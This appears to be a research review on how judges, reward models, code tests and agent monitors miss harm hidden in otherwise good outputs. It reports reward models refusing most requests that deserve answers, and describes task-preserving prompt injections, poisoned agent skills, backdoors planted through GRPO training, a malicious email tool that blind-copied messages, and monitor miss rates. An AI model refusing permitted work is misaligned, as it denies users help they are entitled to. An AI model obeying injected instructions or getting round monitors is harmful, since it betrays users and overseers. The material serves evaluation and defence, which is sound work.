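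Six small reward models in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) seem to prefer refusals whether or not the request deserves one. In the paper's harmlessness results, they were right on 97 to 100 percent of requests that a chatbot should refuse, but on only 3 to 8 percent of those it should answer. For one of the models, an intervention raised accuracy on requests that should be answered from 6 to 71 percent, but lowered accuracy on those that should be refused from nearly 100 to 39 percent. A high score on requests that deserve a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can find harm inside an answer.

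Pathmanathan and Huang tested robustness more directly by rewriting harmful answers in four ways. They made the answers wordier, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled them. All four tests start from an answer that is already harmful. The matching test for a payload would start from a good answer y, add a harmful sentence to make y′, and check how often

r(x, y) > r(x, y′)

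Neither paper reports this comparison. It would be easy to run with a tool such as *MAWILE* (2026), which lets the experimenter specify an edit and how the verdict should change.

### One total or a veto

A judge that detects harm may still give the harmful answer a higher total score. *Tell Me* (2025) describes a mental well-being assistant whose developers used a 12-point rubric to choose between models. The rubric gives up to 3 points each for safety and empathy, and up to 2 each for usefulness, clarity and overall quality. The scores below are invented to illustrate this.

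| Answer | Safety | Empathy | Usefulness | Clarity | Overall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and useful, with one dangerous suggestion | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Safe but impersonal | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

The dangerous answer scores one point higher. A real judge would probably also deduct something for overall quality, but a one-point deduction would only produce a tie. The developers averaged scores over ten prompts, which further reduces the effect of a dangerous answer. A model that lost all 3 safety points on one prompt would lose only 0.3 points on average.

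In general, if h is helpfulness, s is safety and the weights are a and b, the total is

total = a × h + b × s

A gain in helpfulness outweighs a loss of safety whenever a × (gain in h) is larger than b × (loss of s). A veto prevents this by rejecting any answer whose s is below a minimum and ranking the rest by h, so the dangerous answer above would be rejected however warm it was.

A veto also makes false alarms more harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged 7 percent of good answers, a veto would reject every flagged answer, while a total would only lower their scores. None of these text studies compares a total with a veto on the same answers. The nearest evidence is from images, where Ban and colleagues got better results by cancelling the reward when an image contained garbled text than by adding a bonus when it didn't.

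Separate scores at least keep the harm visible, but many harm rubrics are written as if the user were the attacker. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) has its judge grade how far a response fulfils a harmful request. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does the same, although it warns the judge that a fluent or accurate response "may still be maximally harmful". If someone asks for a bread recipe and gets one with a poisonous ingredient, there is no harmful request to fulfil. The harm prompt in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) would suit that case better, because it has the judge check whether the response itself is offensive, helps with something dangerous or gives careless advice.

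### Full context and a direct question

Many of these failures may come from poor set-ups, and a judge with the full context and an explicit question about additions might do much better. Some developers already ask such questions. A medical prompt in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) requires the judge to quote every sentence that might harm a patient. A prompt in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) includes an example of a proper refusal followed by harmful advice, which the judge should label harmful. Neither excerpted prompt comes with a detection rate for additions.

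There is strong evidence for giving judges the full context. In Ghafouri's tests, full context raised Δ from about 0 to 0.81 for faults that didn't affect the final answer, with 7 percent false alarms. Rewording the instructions while keeping the evidence the same changed Δ by at most 0.10. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that the judge detected more errors because it had the source, and that telling it exactly what counts as an error mainly prevented false alarms, by about 3.6 per error-free answer.

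But extra context doesn't always help. When Ghafouri also showed the judges the agent's reasoning, Δ for misreported medical values fell by 0.18. They remained the hardest faults to detect, and a majority vote of the six judges caught only 35 percent of them. Together with a rule-based checker, the vote caught 97 percent of all faults. The checker couldn't raise false alarms on the correct runs, because Ghafouri had kept only runs that passed it.

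Judges that can see the source may detect additions more easily than omissions, the reverse of the pattern for CLIPScore. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were near chance on omissions. A judge can look up an added sentence in the source, but nothing in the note prompts it to search for what was left out.

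Kumar and colleagues did this without a chatbot, using a small model that tests whether one statement follows from another. Given the source, it found 92.7 percent of the errors in 390 answers, about as many as the language model, with a quarter fewer false alarms. But it treated paraphrases as unsupported claims. On another set of summaries, it flagged 96 percent of the false ones but also 92 percent of the correct ones.

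False alarms remain a problem when faults are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 1 run in 100 were faulty, and 63 percent if 5 in 100 were faulty. A medical safety judge in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) rarely missed an unsafe answer, but flagged about four safe answers for each unsafe one it caught. That estimate is based on only six to eight unsafe answers.

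Seeing the full context also doesn't help a judge detect a slant that consists of true statements, like most of the chatbot's steering towards sponsored books. A judge with the whole article could confirm that every sentence of a flattering summary is true and therefore not flag it.

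## Code that passes its tests and carries a security flaw

A grader can run a program, which gives it evidence that it can't get from a summary or a chat answer. Developers usually check code with functional tests, each of which supplies an input and compares the program's result with the expected one. The score is

F = (tests passed) / (all tests)

and benchmarks usually count a program as working only if it passes every test. This is a fidelity score, because the tests come from a description of what the program should do. It is stricter than CLIPScore, since one wrong result is enough to fail. But like the questions in TIFA, the tests cover only what somebody requested.

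Suppose a user asks for a login function, and the tests cover a correct password, a wrong password and an unknown username. The function gives the right answer each time, but it also writes every password to a log file in plain text. All three tests pass because they check only the answer, and anyone who can open the log can read the passwords. A fourth test could log in and then search the log for the password, but only someone who had already thought of the log would write that test.

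The logging is an addition, like a logo on a backpack, but other flaws add nothing visible to the code. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) describes one in the Vyper compiler, where two lines were in the wrong order. The program stored an array's new length before it had copied the data, so a later safety check could pass when it should have failed. Every functional test in the project passes with the lines in either order.

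### Benchmarks that run both kinds of test

Several benchmarks run functional tests and security tests on the same program, so they report how often programs pass both, a joint figure that many image studies lack. In each of the 392 tasks in *BaxBench* (2025), a model writes the server side of a web application. The benchmark runs functional tests on the finished application, then runs attacks written by experts against it. OpenAI's o1 wrote correct programs for about 60 percent of tasks, the highest share of any model, but no model wrote programs that were both correct and secure for more than 35 percent. On average, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs.

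In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested coding agents, which are models that can read a project, edit its files and run commands. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects. For each task, the researchers found a change that had fixed a security flaw, went back to the version before that change, removed the flawed feature and asked an agent to write the feature again. The request doesn't mention the flaw. Most of the security tests are ones the project's developers had added with their fix.

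SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code more often than any other agent tested, for 57.0 percent of tasks. Its code was both working and secure for 11.8 percent, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure. In one of these, a password check gave the correct result but returned immediately when an account had no usable password, instead of taking the usual time. An attacker could use the difference in timing to learn which usernames exist.

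Newer models write working code far more often. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 known vulnerabilities. Its security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. Six agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4 to 25.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both.

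Endor Labs, a company that sells code-security tools, runs an extended version of SusVibes and publishes the results in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. Its most recent figures are in *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. The last column of the table is the difference between the two columns before it. For an attacker, this would correspond to the joint success rate, except that nobody planted these flaws. The final row comes from *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), which used its own set of 48 tasks.

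| Reported by | Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 45.2% |
| Wu, Ge and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 64.4% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 73.7% |
| Endor Labs | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| Haynes | Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |
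| Haynes | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| Endor Labs | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% | 7.5% |

A functional score is weak evidence of security. In the two Cursor rows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 have identical functional scores, but GPT-5.5 wrote secure code more than twice as often.

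Fable 5.2's low functional score has a different cause. Endor Labs removed 63 of its solutions because the model had recalled the project's published fix from its training data. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that such removals lowered Claude Opus 5's functional score from 92.2 to 73.7 percent and its joint figure from 46.4 to 32.4 percent. The software around the model also affects the score. *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had a joint figure of 19.6 percent in Claude Code and 29 percent in Cursor, although timeouts had hurt the Claude Code run.

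### What the gap measures

These benchmarks may make functional tests look worse at catching flaws than they are in general. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the old, flawed version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, which excluded any flaw that ordinary tests would have caught. Wu, Ge and colleagues applied the same rule, and also favoured large projects and complicated fixes when they chose public vulnerabilities. The 64 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol is a rate for hard, security-sensitive tasks. The gap can be much smaller on other tasks, as the 7.5 percent for Sonnet 5.5 shows.

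"Secure" here means only that the benchmark's attacks on the program failed. A new program may have a flaw that the original never had, and the benchmark would have no test for it.

Security tests can also pass vulnerable code or fail secure code. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that many of the tests that came with their public vulnerabilities searched the source text instead of running the program, and a solution could sometimes pass by including certain comments. Experts rewrote the tests. As a control, the researchers then pasted the lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and required that this version fail. Compagna describes the opposite problem in some SusVibes tasks, whose tests require details that a programmer would be very unlikely to guess. Endor Labs excludes those tasks from its scores.

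A security rate alone is harder to interpret because, as Wu, Ge and colleagues point out, a program that does nothing passes every security test. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* that the security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year and found a pass rate of 56 percent. That figure doesn't show how often the same code also worked.

### Which flaws the agents leave in

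The joint rate in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, pooled over the six agents, was 34.3 percent for memory errors, such as writing past the end of an array. It was 2.4 percent for flaws that let an attacker choose which address a server contacts, and 0.7 percent for flaws that reveal private data. Wu, Ge and colleagues suggest that a careful programmer checks array bounds without being asked, whereas deciding which data to withhold requires a policy that the request never states.

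In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that imports archives of settings files. Kimi-K3 wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, and wrote 33 checks of its own, which led it to find and fix a bug. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all 4 security tests, because it used a file parser's default mode, which follows instructions embedded in an uploaded file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode and passed every test. An agent can evidently test its own work thoroughly and still miss a security flaw if all its tests concern the requested behaviour.

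Asking for secure code greatly helps some models. Wu, Ge and colleagues added one sentence to each request, asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's joint rate rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent, while its functional rate fell by only 1.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's joint rate rose by just 1.1 points. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reproduces later BaxBench results in which a general security reminder raised the joint rate from 56 to 66 percent. Instructions that named the expected vulnerabilities raised it to 69 percent but lowered the functional rate from 86 to 81 percent.

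The effect was small in SusVibes, where the agents had already received a general reminder. Telling SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of weakness to avoid raised its joint rate only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. Models can write more secure code than they do unprompted, but many of the flaws remain even when they are told what to avoid.

### Planted flaws

All the flaws counted so far are accidental. Some probably come from flawed code in the training data. Wu, Ge and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. If models repeat flaws that nobody meant them to learn, an attacker might be able to teach them other flaws on purpose.

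*Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies one way this could happen, on coding and mathematics tasks. Several parties, one of them malicious, train a model together with GRPO, a method that scores a group of outputs and reinforces the better ones. The reward mainly checks an output's format and whether its answer is correct, so an output with a correct answer and a malicious addition earns as much as a clean one, and the score can't reveal the attack. GRPO also applies a single advantage to every word of an output, so the model learns the addition along with the solution.

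The security benchmarks would probably miss a backdoor too, because their requests are unlikely to contain the trigger. A defender who knew the trigger could compare flaw rates, as with biased image generators, but even a clean model produces many flaws. Fifty-seven percent of Fable 5.1's working solutions were exploitable. If a backdoor made every working solution exploitable, ten solutions would be enough to raise suspicion, since a clean model with Fable 5.1's rate would produce ten exploitable solutions in a row only about 0.4 percent of the time. If the backdoor raised the rate to 80 percent, a test with the same false alarm rate would need about 60 solutions to catch it nine times out of ten. Both estimates assume that the solutions are independent and that the defender can detect the planted flaw.

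Code is easier to defend than images in one respect, because an exploitable flaw needs fixing whether or not somebody planted it, while a white coat that recurs across images may be harmless. The flaw's origin matters mainly for deciding whether to keep using the model.

### Finding flaws in new code

The benchmarks test for flaws chosen in advance, but a developer with new code doesn't know which flaw to look for. The developer can use static analysis, in which a program searches source code for dangerous patterns without running it, or have a language model review the code. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with its own method, FALCON, on code that three GPT models had written for 119 security-critical tasks.

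FALCON separates finding an attack from judging its result. A language model writes scripts that call the new code with hostile inputs, and FALCON runs them in a sandbox and records what happens. It then uses fixed rules to check for signs of a violation, such as a crash or a leaked secret, and has a language model judge only the unclear cases. FALCON discards scripts that fake a violation, for example by opening a secret file themselves and reporting a leak.

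| Method | Flaws caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, a static analyser | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the code | 72% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash reading the code | 73% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 reading the record of an attack | 99.8% | 24% |
| FALCON's rules, then GPT-5.2 for unclear cases | 99.8% | 2.7% |

The last two rows are the best case, because Le and colleagues supplied the benchmark's own attack inputs. These rows show that a successful attack is easy to recognize once somebody has found it. In practice, FALCON has to find the attack itself. When Le and colleagues used it inside coding agents on SusVibes, with up to five rounds of repair, GPT-5.4's joint rate rose only from 20.3 to 25.3 percent. Some of the remaining failures may be flaws that FALCON found but the agent couldn't fix.

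Other tests of language models as reviewers gave similar results. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports averages over four collections of labelled code. GPT-4.1 caught 76 percent of the flawed samples, and 59 percent of its flags were correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88 percent, but only 52 percent of its flags were correct. If half of the samples were flawed, flagging every sample would give 50 percent correct flags.

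False alarms and misses both matter when so much working code is flawed. Suppose GPT-5.2 reviewed 100 of Fable 5.1's working solutions, 57 of them exploitable, and performed as it did in the table. It would flag 41 of the exploitable solutions and 22 of the secure ones. Of the 37 it passed, 16 (43 percent) would be exploitable. CodeQL would pass 73 of the same 100, and about half of those would be exploitable.

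A developer who relies on human reviewers instead needs them to check every working solution. Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which only 67 were secure. Haynes estimates that checking all 156 would cost about $7,800 at half an hour each, compared with $672 for generating them.

### Repairing and training against a score

A reviewer's verdicts become less reliable when a model revises its code to satisfy them. Le and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini revise its programs over five rounds with four kinds of feedback. For each method, the table shows the rise in the share of programs it classified as secure and the change in the joint rate on hidden tests, both in percentage points.

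| Feedback from | Programs the method considered secure | Programs that work and are secure |
|---|---|---|
| FALCON | +33.3 | +25.2 |
| CodeQL | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| A language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0 |
| A language model writing tests with expected results | +11.8 | −1.7 |

The third row is the most worrying for anyone who uses a language model as the only reviewer. After the revisions, the model reviewing the code classified far more programs as secure, but the hidden tests showed no improvement.

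Training on functional tests alone should do nothing to discourage a flaw that those tests miss. Le and colleagues trained small coding models with the reward

r = (1 − λ) × r_func + λ × r_sec

where r_func is the share of functional tests passed, r_sec is a security score and λ is 0.5. With λ = 0, only the functional tests would count. A login function that logs passwords and one that doesn't would then earn the same reward, and in GRPO the same advantage. If leaving out a safety check made the tests easier to pass, training would favour leaving it out. This is a prediction, because all six of their training set-ups included a security score.

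Results from Le and colleagues show that a weak security score isn't enough. They tested REAL, a method from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (2025) that rewards code for passing both unit tests and static analysis. That paper reports better joint results than its baselines in most tests. But when Le and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on REAL's security score, its reward kept rising while its joint rate on hidden tests eventually fell. The final joint rate was 38.8 percent, compared with 49.3 percent for training with FALCON and 57.3 percent for the two combined.

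Evidence from commercial models is mixed, and their developers change many things at once between versions. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many SusVibes tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks for which all four tested models had written working code, 21.4 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over three agents. The secure share of working solutions rose from 32.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 to 42.9 percent for Fable 5.1. Haynes calls this a step change, although Claude Opus 5 had already reached 43.9 percent.

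## Agents that finish the user's task and the attacker's

An agent with access to a user's email, files or bank account can do harm at once by taking an action the user didn't ask for, whereas a flaw in generated code does no harm until somebody exploits it or it causes a failure. If the agent also finishes the user's task, the user may have no reason to check what else it did.

Attackers can make an agent carry out their task alongside the user's through prompt injection. They put text in a web page, an email or some other data that a tool returns to the agent, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. A language model receives both requests and data as text, with no formal boundary between them. Wording alone can't distinguish them, because the same sentence can be either, depending on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives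 the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is part of the material if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions.

Chang and colleagues also distinguish injections by what the attacker wants to happen to the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to their supervisor. If an injection makes the agent send it only to the attacker, the supervisor will probably ask where it is. If the agent sends it to both, the supervisor still receives it and has no reason to ask. Chang and colleagues call this second kind "task preserving" and classify three of six publicly documented attacks on real products this way. In one of the three, an agent resolving a public GitHub issue at its user's request also published information from the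 user's private repositories.

### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that later studies still use. It has 97 user tasks set in a simulated office suite, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank, and combining these tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 test cases. Programs check the outcome, for example whether money went to the wrong account, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language-model judge.

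The benchmark has three measures:

- Usefulness without attack is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there are no injections.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task "without any adversarial side effects".
- The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

None of the three measures distinguishes an agent that pays the user's bill and also sends money to the attacker from one that ignores the bill and only pays the attacker. Both runs count as a successful attack and as a failure of usefulness.

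GPT-4o completed 69.0 percent of tasks without an attack and 50.1 percent under attack, and attacks succeeded in 47.7 percent of cases. The 19-point fall in usefulness could consist of runs in which the agent abandoned the user's task, or of runs in which it finished both tasks. The joint success rate could be anything from 0 to 47.7 percent. The bounds given at the start of the report don't narrow this, because they need the share of all runs in which the user's task succeeded, with or without side effects. (Another table gives 57.7 percent for what seems to be the same attack. That is probably a misprint, since it would add up to more than 100 percent with a usefulness of 50.1.)

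Later work with the same benchmark does not always report the joint rate, which is how often the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. The main metrics in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) are attack success, usefulness, and success within a number of attempts, none of which is a joint rate. Chang and colleagues also reuse AgentDojo's tasks, but they count the user's task as complete whatever else the agent did, so "usefulness under attack" means different things in different papers. Their definition does allow the joint rate to be bounded using the two separate rates. In one of their tests, the agent completed 90 percent of user tasks and 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded, so the joint rate was between 0 and 7.5 percent.

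### Counting runs in which both tasks succeed

*SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the joint rate directly. It studies skills, which are packages of instructions, documents and scripts that users install to help an agent with specialised work. A poisoned skill resembles a prompt injection, but the agent has more reason to obey it because it is supposed to follow the skills its user installs. The table covers 687 cases in which the payload was in the skill from the start.

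| Agent and model | Both succeed | Only the user's task | Only the attack | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 10.8% | 38.0% | 16.6% | 34.6% |
| OpenCode, Qwen3.6 27B | 22.9% | 11.4% | 31.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 24.7% | 23.9% | 27.7% | 23.7% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 36.5% | 19.2% | 27.2% | 17.0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 42.8% | 8.4% | 38.6% | 10.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 43.1% | 4.9% | 43.2% | 8.7% |
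| Average | 30.1% | 17.6% | 30.7% | 21.5% |

Judging by the averages, agents completed the user's task in about 50 percent of the runs with a successful attack and 45 percent of the runs without one, so a finished task was almost no evidence that the attack had failed. Opus 4.7 finished the task less often when the attack succeeded (39 percent, against 52 percent otherwise), while Qwen3.6 finished it more often. Some agents may finish more tasks when attacks succeed because opening a skill's files both helps the agent do the job and exposes it to the payload. Ning and colleagues found that many attacks failed only because the agent never opened the poisoned file.

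They also tested 192 cases in which the first task looks harmless but silently changes the skill, and the harm comes when the agent reuses the skill for a later task. The joint rate averaged 19.6 percent in these cases. Someone who checked only the first session would find a completed task and no harm yet.

In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Their agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, and the attacker controls a forum post that the agent has to read. Programs then check the computer's files, services and permissions. An automated attacker that learned from its failures had up to ten attempts per case. It succeeded in 54 percent of 50 cases against Claude Opus 4.6, 24 percent against Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash.

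The last two models had resisted nearly every attack in the same cases when the researchers used the benchmark's fixed, handwritten injection, which succeeded 4 and 0 percent of the time. But ten attempts is generous. If each attempt had the same chance of success, a 24 percent success rate over ten attempts would correspond to less than 3 percent per attempt. The attacker also received detailed feedback on what the agent had done, which most real attackers would not get. The two models' rates of 24 and 28 percent represent 12 and 14 of 50 cases, a difference too small to show that one model is more vulnerable than the other.

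### Whether the final reply gives the attack away

A user who doesn't read the agent's log can judge what it did only from its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers tried to exploit this. The security company Gray Swan organised it with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

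The competition did not require the agent to finish the user's task. In one scenario, the user asks which emails are urgent, and the agent marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, which looks fine but is wrong. The competition's success rates are therefore not joint success rates in the sense used here, although the victims would be just as unaware of the attack.

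The agent's reply to the user revealed many of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and its reply met the concealment criteria in about 53 percent of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the criteria 24 percent of the time. Reading the reply would have helped in a good share of the remaining cases, but it is a poor safeguard if an attacker can keep trying until the reply doesn't reveal the attack.

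Participants chose their own targets, could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so these percentages don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. They do suggest that some later models are harder to attack. When the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites OpenAI's own figures from October 2026 for a newer model. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent for robustness against direct injections and 97.13 percent against injections in outside content. The second score implies that about 1 in 35 of those injections succeeded, but it doesn't measure how often the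 agent also finished the user's task.

### An email tool that copied every message

In September 2025, an attack of this kind reached real users without any injected instruction. The harmful code was in an MCP server that AI assistants used to send email. An MCP server is a program that connects an assistant to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol standard.

Postmark, an email delivery company, maintains a legitimate server of this type on GitHub. Someone copied its code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News (2025) dates the upload to 15 September. Version 1.0.16 followed on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. That version added one line that blind-copied every email to an outside address. The intended recipients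 still got their messages, and the assistant still got confirmation that it had sent them.

Koi, a security company, found the line. Koi says its software flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed, and its researchers then examined the code. Koi sells this kind of software, so its account is also an advertisement, but the method makes sense. As with a backdoored image generator, the addition is much easier to find with a clean copy for comparison, and here both the previous version and Postmark's own code were clean.

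SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* says that Koi published its findings on a Thursday. This was probably 25 September, because Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) is dated the 26th. By then, the copying had been possible for about eight days. The developer did not answer Koi's request for an explanation but deleted the package from npm. The deletion did not remove it from computers where people had already installed it. Paubox reports that Postmark said the package was not its own and that its services were unaffected.

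The figures for how many people it affected are mostly guesses. Koi gives 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that 20 percent of these were in active use, which it turns into 300 organisations. It then assumes 10 to 50 emails a day from each:

1,500 × 0.2 = 300 organisations

300 × 10 = 3,000 emails a day, and 300 × 50 = 15,000

Only the first number comes from a count, and it measures downloads rather than organisations. One company can download a package many times, and automated systems download packages that nobody uses. The Hacker News and ThaiCERT both put the total at about 1,643 downloads, which would include any copies of the earlier, harmless versions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* applies the 20 percent to 15,000 users and reports 300, but the result would be 3,000, so the 15,000 is presumably a mistake. None of these accounts gives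 the number of emails the developer received.

Koi also says that after 15 good versions, developers trusted the package in their daily work, and warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns malicious. If the upload date is right, the package stayed benign for about two days. Its total of 1,643 downloads fits that timeline better than months of 1,500 downloads a week.

### Comparing results and comparing actions

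A monitor can compare the final result with the request, or it can compare every action with what the request authorises. Let R be the results that the user asked for and S everything that is true after the run. Let A be the actions the agent took and P the actions that the request permits. The two checks are

result check: R is contained in S

action check: A is contained in P

When the agent sends the report to both the supervisor and the attacker, the result check passes because R contains only "the supervisor has the report", which is true after the run. The action check fails because P doesn't include sending the report to a stranger. Kasaei and Rohban's lower and upper bounds make the same distinction for images.

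An action check also has to examine the details of each action. The agent could add a second recipient to the user's email, and a list of the tools it used would show only the expected call to the email tool. Chang and colleagues point out that an attack that changes only such details and lets the user's task succeed evades checks on both the sequence of actions and the result.

In the postmark-mcp case, even a complete record of the assistant's calls would have looked normal, because the assistant named the right recipient and the tool then added an outside address. A monitor would have had to check the emails leaving the tool, so Koi advises users to search their email logs for that address. Agents can also miss payloads in a skill's scripts, which they often run without reading. Ning and colleagues report that Opus 4.7 fell for 69.6 percent of payloads in scripts and 20.8 percent of those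 in documents. They present this as a general pattern, but in their table the two GPT models fell for payloads in documents more often than those in scripts.

Deciding what belongs in P is harder. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, so the file legitimately determines who gets the money and how much. The more a user delegates, the less an agent or a monitor can tell from the request alone what belongs in P. *AutoDojo* (2026), a successor to AgentDojo that generates new attacks, measured the effect on banking tasks with an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash. Attacks succeeded in 13.9 percent of cases when the user had specified the task fully and 66.7 percent when the user had left the action open.

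Agents also take many harmless actions that nobody requested, such as looking up an address, just as image generators add furniture that the prompt didn't mention. Ning and colleagues used a balanced subset of 200 runs to test a monitor that decided at each step whether to block the agent, based on the user's task, the skill and all earlier steps.

| Model used as monitor | Attacks missed, fixed payload | Other runs blocked, fixed payload | Attacks missed, delayed payload | Other runs blocked, delayed payload |
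|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 42% | 12% | 40% |
| Sonnet 5 | 36% | 26% | 44% | 14% |

If 1 run in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 1 in 440 of GPT-5.6 Terra's blocks would be correct at the fixed-payload rates. That may be too pessimistic, because the "other runs" also involved poisoned skills and differed only in that the attack didn't succeed, so some of the blocks may have been justified. The test has no runs with clean skills, so it doesn't measure how often the monitor interrupts ordinary work.

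### What the defences cost in completed tasks

A developer can limit what the agent is able to do instead of judging each action. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple version, in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside data and then has no access to the others. If the user wants a summary of their emails, the agent can read email but not send it. The table compares this tool filter with other defences, using only runs under attack.

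| Model | Defence | Attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 47.7% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | Detector that stops the agent | 8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | Tool filter | 7.5% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | DeBERTa, a small detector | 7.5% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | PromptArmor, which removes injected text | 7.5% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | CaMeL, which restricts actions | 2.5% | 27.5% |

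The GPT-4o rows come from Debenedetti and colleagues, who exclude runs with side effects from the last column. The tool filter cut successful attacks by more than four fifths, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without the filter. But in 17 percent of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the filter couldn't block it. Sending a report to an additional recipient is an attack of this kind. If attacks succeeded at the undefended rate in that 17 percent of cases and never elsewhere, the overall rate would be about 8 percent, close to the measured rate. The filter also fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need.

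The GPT-5.6-Luna rows come from Chang and colleagues. Without a defence, the model resisted the attacks in all 40 AgentDojo cases they selected and completed every user task. They then rewrote the 40 cases so that each attack concerned the same subject as the user's task, took effect only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 17.5 percent of cases without a defence, and in 20 percent with MELON, a defence that compares the agent's behaviour with and without the user's task. The conditions may explain why MELON did not help, since an instruction that depends on the user's request can stay inactive when MELON hides that request.

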